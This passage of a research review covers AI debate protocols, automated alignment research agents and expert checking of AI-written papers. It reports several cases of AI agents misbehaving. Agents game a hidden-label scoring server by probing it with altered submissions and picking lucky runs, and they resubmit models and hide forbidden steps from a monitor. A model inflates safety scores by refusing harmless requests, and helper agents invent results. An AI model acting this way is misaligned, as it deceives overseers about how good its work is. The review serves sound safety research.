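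Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to the details of an argument, but this helps only if the opponent can then find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of them necessary and exactly one of them wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps because another method gives a different answer, but can't say which step fails. The dishonest debater doesn't know either, so questioning it doesn't reveal the error. If the honest debater challenges one step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. The two sides would have to check 500 steps for an even chance, which would save the judge little work compared with reading the whole argument.

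Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments deliberately. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. The debater then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody can tell which. The debater can then split each assertion in a similar way, giving four assertions, still with only one false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions with a single error.

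One example from cryptography is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can say that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. To know which half to attack, the honest debater would have to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But they built less recognizable versions for all the physics questions they studied.

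The judge can't just side with whoever says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, checks a few steps and finds nothing wrong. The judge can't identify dishonest arguments by their length, because the honest ones were long too. One honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. To favour the honest side on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

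Experts also know many things they can't break down into steps for a layperson. A physicist may be right to distrust an approach, or an alignment researcher to doubt an experiment, because similar ones have gone wrong before. Debate is poorly suited to this kind of knowledge because the expert has no chain of reasoning to show the judge.

The evidence comes from a small group that built the misleading arguments itself and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. It shows that the problem occurs but not how often a debater could exploit it. The honest debaters might also have done better by offering several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain of reasoning. If a conclusion can be false only when at least 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 22 steps at random will find an error about 90 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded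 that debate might let people trust only arguments that are robust in this way or small enough to search.

### Estimating instead of locating

The doubly-efficient protocol that Irving checked in Lean avoids the problem because the proposer has to write out every step, but that limits it to arguments short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to keep the shortcut of following only one subclaim at a time. The opponent no longer has to find the error and only has to say how likely each subclaim is:

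1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, assuming particular answers to the ones before it.
3. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the two repeat the process.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

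The prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts the direction of an error. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's estimate with the person's judgement. In earlier rounds, it checks whether the estimate for a claim agrees with the estimates for its subclaims. The stakes rise steeply from round to round, so an estimator that lies early loses more when caught than it gained by lying.

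Suppose the prover divides the faulty chain of 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100. The estimator knows that one block contains an error but not which one, so it gives each a 90 per cent chance of being sound. It can still give the conclusion a probability near zero, because if the first nine blocks are sound, the tenth must contain the error. When the prover picks a block and splits it into ten, the estimator gives each part 99 per cent, and after another split it gives each single step 99.9 per cent. If the prover says "too low" about a randomly chosen step, it will usually be right, but the estimate will be only 0.1 percentage points too low. One time in 1,000 the step will be the faulty one and the estimate will be 99.9 points too high, so on average the prover gains nothing unless it knows where the error is.

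The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover. The estimator's computation grows roughly as 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. 4^q is about a million for 10 subclaims and about a trillion for 20, so each split must have few subclaims. The proof builds the estimator by a method that needs the right answers at every step, which nobody would have in practice. Experiments would be needed to find out whether ordinary training would produce an equally good estimator.

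### The stability condition

For an honest prover to win, its argument must be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability much like the sensitivity limit K in their earlier protocol, but apply it to each split of a claim into subclaims. In the main theorem, if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ε/2. Otherwise a dishonest estimator could defeat a true claim by slightly doubting every subclaim.

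Suppose there are eleven true subclaims and ε = 0.1, which allows the conclusion's probability to move by five percentage points. If the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of just over 90 per cent instead of 100, a conclusion that needs all eleven falls to about 31 per cent, far outside the limit. A conclusion that needs only a majority stays above 99.9 per cent.

A false claim loses on average whether or not the argument is stable, so the stability condition limits how useful the protocol is rather than how safe it is. But the protocol rejects an honest chain of 1,000 steps along with the faulty one, so it doesn't solve the 2020 problem of telling the two apart.

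Like the limit on K, the condition excludes the many real arguments in which every step matters. A claim that a model can't escape from its test environment, for example, requires every way out to be closed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability the main limitation of their work. They suggest supporting each judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The protocol is then safe only if the evidence is independent, which the protocol can't check. Ten experiments that all suggest a model is honest aren't independent if the model can recognize them all as tests.

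### A simpler protocol with the same limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a random draw. One debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent wins at once if the argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few errors would be enough to overturn it. Otherwise the opponent draws a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last claim.

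In their example, an AI agent has written a social-science paper, and everyone agrees that one of its statistical assumptions is justified if most of the published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and the agent says that 66 support it. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so the agent has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would then expose a false report at least a quarter of the time. If the agent claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false report could change the result, so the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive.

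Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. If its value is s, the opponent can pick a subclaim at random, with the odds set so that the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/s, wherever the errors are. The sensitivity is about 4 for the 66 papers and 1,000 for the chain of 1,000 steps. If an argument has d levels of subclaims, each with a sensitivity of at most s, the opponent has at least a 1 in s^d chance of exposing a false claim in one debate. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 293 debates would catch a false claim 99 per cent of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, a judge without this method would have about 970,000 claims to check at the lowest level.

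The new protocol's guarantee holds for every question, whereas that of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. This should make training easier. The opponent also needs to understand only how the argument is structured, not which subclaims are false.

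But the protocol handles exactly the same class of arguments. A single error in a chain of 1,000 steps is still found one time in 1,000. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given breakdown of a claim if it treats human judgement as a black box. They doubt that anyone could avoid doing so, since that would require something like reading the code that produces a person's judgements. Their example also depends on the rule that most papers must support the assumption, so the protocol will confirm a mistake if the whole field has made it.

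*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent because, in practice, both AI systems may be untruthful. Its guarantees hold only if a small share of wrong answers from the oracle doesn't change the result, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge has to read only about 23 bits of a debate about a computation with a million elementary operations. This saves the judge time but doesn't help a debater find an error.

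People also make mistakes when they check a single step. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for this in a model where a person questions one AI system. As in block checking, each further check adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. They have tested the procedure only in simulations where AI systems take the person's place.

### How much debate helps judges

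Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate did well in studies from 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. So some of the benefit came from debaters finding the right passage rather than from better checking.

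Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They scored the judge on how well it recognized both right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs.

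Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and neither held for the other two, so these five pairs don't show which matters more. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to a single critique. Debate can therefore use fewer rounds on problems like these, where a judge can test an objection directly, for instance by running the code on one input. These results are weak evidence about cross-examination, which is meant for arguments that nobody can test so easily.

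The newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people as judges on ten technologies that most of the public knows little about, such as supersonic airliners. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in most conditions, and then chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the technology. AI judges took the same test, and the table shows their results when their instructions included no such belief.

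| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for individual people is statistically significant, but they started below 50 per cent, so their accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The percentages match 53 right answers out of 92, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the result isn't clearly better than guessing. Adding the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group gives better evidence and raises the figure to 61.3 per cent, still far below the 90 per cent that the OpenAI team wanted. The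 debates were also short, with three turns of at most 100 words for each side, and had no cross-examination.

The results for AI judges vary by model. The improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma are statistically significant, but the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 is not. Carro and colleagues also gave panels of seven AI judges conflicting beliefs and let them discuss the debate. In panels that mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion didn't help, and copies with a correct minority view gave it up more often than copies with a wrong one.

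An AI system trained through debate can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, and the first replies before an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces this exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite another experiment where debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. Any safety case that relies on debate would have to show that this exploitation stays within limits.

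None of these experiments tested debate on a research claim. They used physics problems, mathematics, code, puzzles and facts about technology, and the researchers already knew the right answers. Li and colleagues include a social-science paper only as an illustration. A first test could use preprints whose authors later corrected an error, like those Barkallah and colleagues used to try block checking. One debater would defend the original result and the other would attack it, before a judge from a neighbouring field. This test would still leave out errors that no one has found yet, including the kind that the physics debaters could not locate.

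## Anthropic's automated researchers: experiments scored on hidden data

In two Anthropic studies from 2026, AI agents invented training methods, and a separate program tested each method on data whose answers the agents could not see. Researchers can score judges in debate experiments in a similar way because they already know the right answers. The agents' research is outcome-gradable, meaning that a score measures its success. Agents can therefore propose hundreds of methods without an expert having to judge each one.

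### Performance gap recovered

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The team chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the weak model stands in for those people. It labels a set of examples, for instance by picking the better of two chat replies, and some of its labels are wrong. The agents had to find a way to train the strong model on these labels without teaching it the weak model's mistakes.

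The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (accuracy with the new method − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model)

The new method trains the strong model on the weak model's labels. "Accuracy with correct labels" is the same strong model's accuracy after training on the right answers. Suppose the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time with correct labels. If a new method gets the strong model to 75 per cent, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so the PGR is 0.75. A score of 0 means that the strong model is no more accurate than the weak one, and a score of 1 means that it is as accurate as it would be with correct labels.

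### Nine agents and a remote server

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results and shared findings and code with one another. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels for the training and test data from the sandboxes. To test a method, an agent sent its model's predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the hidden labels and returned the PGR. The team stored the shared findings and code outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

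Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. In a run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. These agents still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), but made much less progress than the agents with directions.

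For the human baseline, two of the authors spent 7 days tuning four published methods on the chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in 5 days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 for computing and model use.

The comparison favours the agents because the authors were tuning existing methods rather than searching for new ones, and nine agents can try far more ideas than two people. The $18,000 also excludes the work of building a test that is hard to game, which Wen and colleagues say took substantial effort.

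Many of the agents' methods are easy to follow. One, which scored 0.68, trains the strong model first on the half of the labels that the weak model was most sure about, then more cautiously on all of them. A more complicated method, which scored 0.93, rewards the strong model for giving the same verdict when the two replies swap places, a check that needs no correct labels.

### How the agents gamed the score

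The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths task, where the model had to judge whether an answer was right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which solutions came from the same AI model and which models' solutions were more often right. The resulting predictions were often correct, but they didn't show how to learn from a weak teacher.

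Agents could also exploit the server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing from the PGR which answer was right. Repeating this for every question in a 1,000-question test would reveal all the labels after 1,001 submissions. The agents did it for the five examples they were least sure about. If the test was that size and the gap between teacher and ceiling was 20 percentage points, five labels could add at most 0.025 to the PGR.

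Agents also trained the same method many times with different random numbers, kept the version with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. Suppose 100 versions are equally good, but chance moves each one's measured accuracy up or down by about one percentage point. The highest-scoring one will score about 2.5 points above its true accuracy, which adds 0.125 to the PGR when the gap is 20 points.

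Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was essentially a validation set, meaning data for tuning a method, because the server accepted unlimited submissions. The labels were hidden, but every score gave the agents some information about them. The 0.97 is therefore not a held-out test result, which requires data that the researcher could not use during development. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks again.

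None of the team had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the environment to block some, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, though nobody can be sure it caught them all. The team had the agents develop their methods on the chat dataset, which was least vulnerable to shortcuts in the data, so the main result is less exposed to them than the maths and coding scores would have been.

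### Trying the methods on new data

For a proper held-out test, Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had developed on chat data to maths and coding. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to add or remove parts. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

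Testing the methods on different questions from the same task would have been a weaker test. The maths and coding tasks each had a second test set with harder or differently sourced questions, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem may be a good guess in more than one competition.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how reliable each of the teacher's labels is. Suppose the strong model initially gives reply A a 60 per cent chance of being better than reply B, but the teacher labels B as better. If the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time on similar examples, the chance that A is better falls to 39 per cent, so the method favours B. If the teacher is right only 55 per cent of the time, the chance is 55 per cent and the method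 favours A. The method then trains the strong model on these estimates, uses the improved model to revise them, and trains again.

The method gained 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the last example, a strong model that started at 51 per cent for A instead of 60 would end at 46 per cent, so the method would still favour the teacher's mistaken choice. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model for a one-word choice without letting it reason first.

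Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but according to the technical report, it reached 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best method. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer, but not whether the best one would transfer.

### How long the checking took

Wen and colleagues, who checked the automated researchers' methods themselves, write that they spend "far less time understanding and verifying their solutions than we would proposing them ourselves". They don't say how many hours they spent, and the remark is about understanding a method. To find out whether its score was genuine, people also had to spot tricks they had not expected and build tests on other data.

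Wen and colleagues expect the gap to shrink if developers reward agents only for results, because a high score doesn't depend on anyone understanding the method. Some ideas already struck them as alien. One, which reached 0.75, keeps a training example if, among other things, the weak model gave the same label to examples that the strong model represents similarly. People can still follow that reasoning, but Wen and colleagues fear that science could become "merely hill-climbing", with agents raising a score by means that nobody can explain. They suggest training agents to make their work legible, but have not tested this.

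### Ten measured failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* applied the approach to behaviour that developers want to remove from their models. The paper covers ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours trying to fix it in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

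The score has the same form as PGR, with a perfect benchmark score in place of the model trained on correct labels:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. Uneven progress lowers the score. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gaps has an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

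Chen and colleagues designed the pipeline to prevent the kinds of gaming seen in April. Agents had to submit trained models instead of lists of predictions, so they could no longer change one answer and see how the score changed. They knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on but never saw the test questions. The pipeline also held out one further benchmark completely. The agents didn't know which it was, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

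Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper, without results, explaining its method. The system then froze the paper so the agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the score. One AI monitor checked the code for use of forbidden data or help from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the run.

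| Failure | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% | Choosing between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new type of disguise |
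| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violations | 57% | European data protection rules |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark the agents used |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 26% | False premises in longer conversations |

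The percentages are for the best method on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on. On the held-out benchmarks, the best method did better than the untrained model for all ten failures. The held-out tests were less demanding for power seeking and privacy, because they used another part of a benchmark the agents had worked on.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out results to decide which of the leading methods to test further. Because the held-out benchmarks had now influenced the selection, the final test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every type of failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

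### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

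The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human score. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the checks on the model's general abilities and scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

The human researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their ideas. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and reported the best one. Its score is partly luck because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

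The size of the agents' lead depends heavily on which figures are compared. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap on average over several runs, against 20 per cent for the six human ideas. But the first figure averages only winning methods, while the second averages single attempts. Anthropic also reports a much smaller lead for the agents' best deception method, which did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

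The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a human researcher's proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. That suggests their advantage came mainly from testing many variations, which they can do only when a reliable score is available.

### Does a higher score mean a safer model?

Petri gives some evidence on this question, because the agents in these runs were not trying to improve its results. Chen and colleagues used it to test four methods from different points in the rankings for two failures. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores mean safer behaviour.

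| Model | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method tested | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For hidden instructions, the winning method's benchmark gains carried over well. For deception, the winning method closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the Petri score by less than two points, no better than the method near the middle. The lowest-ranked method had slightly improved benchmark scores but made the model significantly worse than no training. With four methods and two failures, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether progress stops in the upper half of the ranking or only slows.

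A held-out benchmark can also mislead. In another run, agents tried to make a model less obedient to hidden instructions, but had only one benchmark to improve. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark and 69 per cent on the usual held-out one. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other. If the team had looked only at the held-out benchmark, it would have concluded that the method worked in general.

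A method can also raise the score while damaging abilities that the score doesn't measure. The pipeline rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But the tests for these were short, so the pipeline rejected a method only if a result fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues accept that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

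In a separate run, agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version closed 48 per cent of the gap, but the pipeline rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best version that passed closed 22 per cent. The agents didn't need to cheat to get the higher score, because refusing more often is an easy way to make a model look safe. The pipeline detected the problem only because someone had decided in advance to measure refusals.

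Monitoring found less outright cheating than in April. The monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, and none of these became a reported result. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and it relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

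### From the benchmark to alignment

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because each fix is tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. People still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Before accepting a benchmark, the team read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour. This check requires little reading for a test that can score hundreds of methods, and it involves most of the remaining human judgement.

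Deception shows how much depends on that judgement. The benchmarks test whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. A model might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then name Sydney when a user offers a tip for a different answer. The winning method trains the model to give its original answer with or without the tip. It also shows the model pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user writes.

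This is a useful improvement, and anyone can rerun the experiment using the code and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues have published. But a model that answers consistently about capital cities could still mislead its developers about its own aims, especially if it recognised their tests. The pipeline can show that a particular method raises a particular score by a certain amount, but a rerun can't settle the fuzzy question of whether that score reflects honesty in general.

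A related limitation of PGR is that calculating it requires correct labels, both to train the comparison model and to score the test. Developers have these labels for maths answers and chat preferences, but not for the questions where they would most need a weak supervisor to guide a stronger system. For those questions, they would have to assume that a method still works when they can't check the answers. Anthropic hopes to use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier research, which would make this assumption especially important.

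Chen and colleagues also tested the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on a Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. This is much more encouraging than the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4, but the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured and doesn't apply directly to overall alignment.

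They also did not test whether the improvements in any of their models persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures have no benchmark because they are too rare to observe reliably or appear only in the newest models. Agents could design measures for these failures, but people would then have to check the measures as well as the methods. When research has no agreed measure, experts still have to judge the results one by one.

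## AI-run studies that the original authors rejected

Many research questions have no score that an agent can try to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two such questions, each from a paper that human researchers had written but not yet made public. Original authors of each paper reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected it both times.

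### Two unpublished questions

The human papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions that weren't public, so the agents could not have looked up the answers or memorized them in training.

One question was whether a language model's persona traits, such as cheerfulness or caution, can be measured and controlled separately by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because a persona can affect whether a model exploits flaws in its training or takes actions nobody approved.

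The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the model's internal workings and goes off only when accuracy falls, not whenever the data change.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for GPUs. It could search the web, start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The team stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

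The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with code to reproduce every result. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's April study, they didn't game anything significant. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The agents also gave up on ideas too early. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

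### The authors' objections

The persona agent chose five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It trained a model towards each trait and treated the resulting change in the weights as a direction. Directions for the same trait were similar across training runs, while those for different traits overlapped little.

David Africa of the AI Security Institute gave this paper 2 out of 6, a reject. The traits looked hand-picked to him, and the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The paper mainly measured each trait by the share of the model's words that came from a list for that trait. Africa called this potentially circular, since the agent had trained the model on text typical of the trait. In the agent's experiments, the method also showed no advantage over steering the model's internal activity directly, so he couldn't see what it was for. He was interested in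 one finding, that a model trained on the style of misaligned answers did not go on to give seriously misaligned ones.

The TabPFN agent tried several internal signals, found that none beat methods that ignore the model's internals, and argued that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the work 1 out of 6, the lowest score, and called this generalization a "proof by example" fallacy. He knew from his own work that the signals the agent tried don't help, but he objected to drawing the same conclusion about all the others. If one in ten possible signals worked, six chosen at random would all fail about 53 per cent of the time.

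The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. Nguyen found that the main text and the appendix described two different versions of it, and that both repeated published work. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, they had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they are co-authors of the study. Africa remarked in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. But concluding that all possible signals fail because a few did is a mistake regardless of who points it out, and Kirgis and colleagues have published the full reviews.

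AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults. One told the TabPFN agent that six failed statistics did not rule out an advantage. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. These reviews don't show that AI reviewers can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

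Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the original software had caused the poor results. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one or writing it up. It used a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, and it honestly reported a negative result. The team again judged the experiments too small and found no new contribution. They report no review of this run by the original authors, so it is better evidence for the team's account of how agents fail than for the original authors' verdicts.

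### Three levels of reproduction

Checking an experiment can mean three different things:

1. The code reruns, so the same code and data give the same number.
2. The number comes out again under changed conditions, such as new data, another model or code that someone else wrote.
3. The conclusion follows from the number.

Suppose that training a model on verbose text raises the share of its words that are on the "verbose" list from 4 to 12 per cent (the figures are invented). Rerunning the code gives 12 per cent again, and another model gives 11. The result has passed the first two checks, but the model may have picked up some vocabulary without becoming more long-winded.

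The authors' objections can be sorted by what would expose each one:

| Objection | Study | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The results don't extend to ten traits | Personas | Changed conditions |
| The alarm is much weaker on real data | TabPFN | Changed conditions |
| The agent rewrote a rival method instead of running its public code | TabPFN | Changed conditions |
| Typical words serve for both training and scoring | Personas | Asking whether the conclusion follows |
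| A few failures count as proof that nothing works | TabPFN | Asking whether the conclusion follows |
| The paper describes two different alarms | TabPFN | Comparing the text with the code |
| The alarm repeats published work | TabPFN | Knowing the literature |
| The method has no clear use | Personas | Judging what is worth knowing |

Rerunning the code would not have exposed any of these problems. The agents themselves had run the tests behind the first two objections and reported the results. The last two objections aren't about correctness, so a paper could pass all three checks and still deserve rejection because of them.

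Kirgis and colleagues write that they studied only two papers because this kind of grading takes experts days. The agents needed almost no human time to produce the research, so people spent longer checking it than producing it.

### PaperBench and its 8,316 items

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tries to build one large judgement, whether someone has replicated a paper, from thousands of small ones. The OpenAI team chose 20 papers from ICML 2024, another large machine-learning conference. An agent has to write the code for each paper's experiments from scratch, without seeing the original code. The graders then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so they can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

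Each paper has a rubric structured as a tree. The top item is the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and the levels below divide it into smaller requirements until an expert could judge each one in under 15 minutes. Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. The whole process took several weeks per paper. The lowest items pass or fail, and each item above them scores the weighted average of the items directly below it. If the code has weight 3 and scores 50 per cent, and the results have weight 1 and score zero, the total is 37.5 per cent.

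Reading a submission against hundreds of items takes an expert around 12 hours, so the team had an AI model, o3-mini, do it for about $66. They compared its grades with human ones on five papers using F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The AI grader scored 0.83 overall, but its reliability depended on the type of item:

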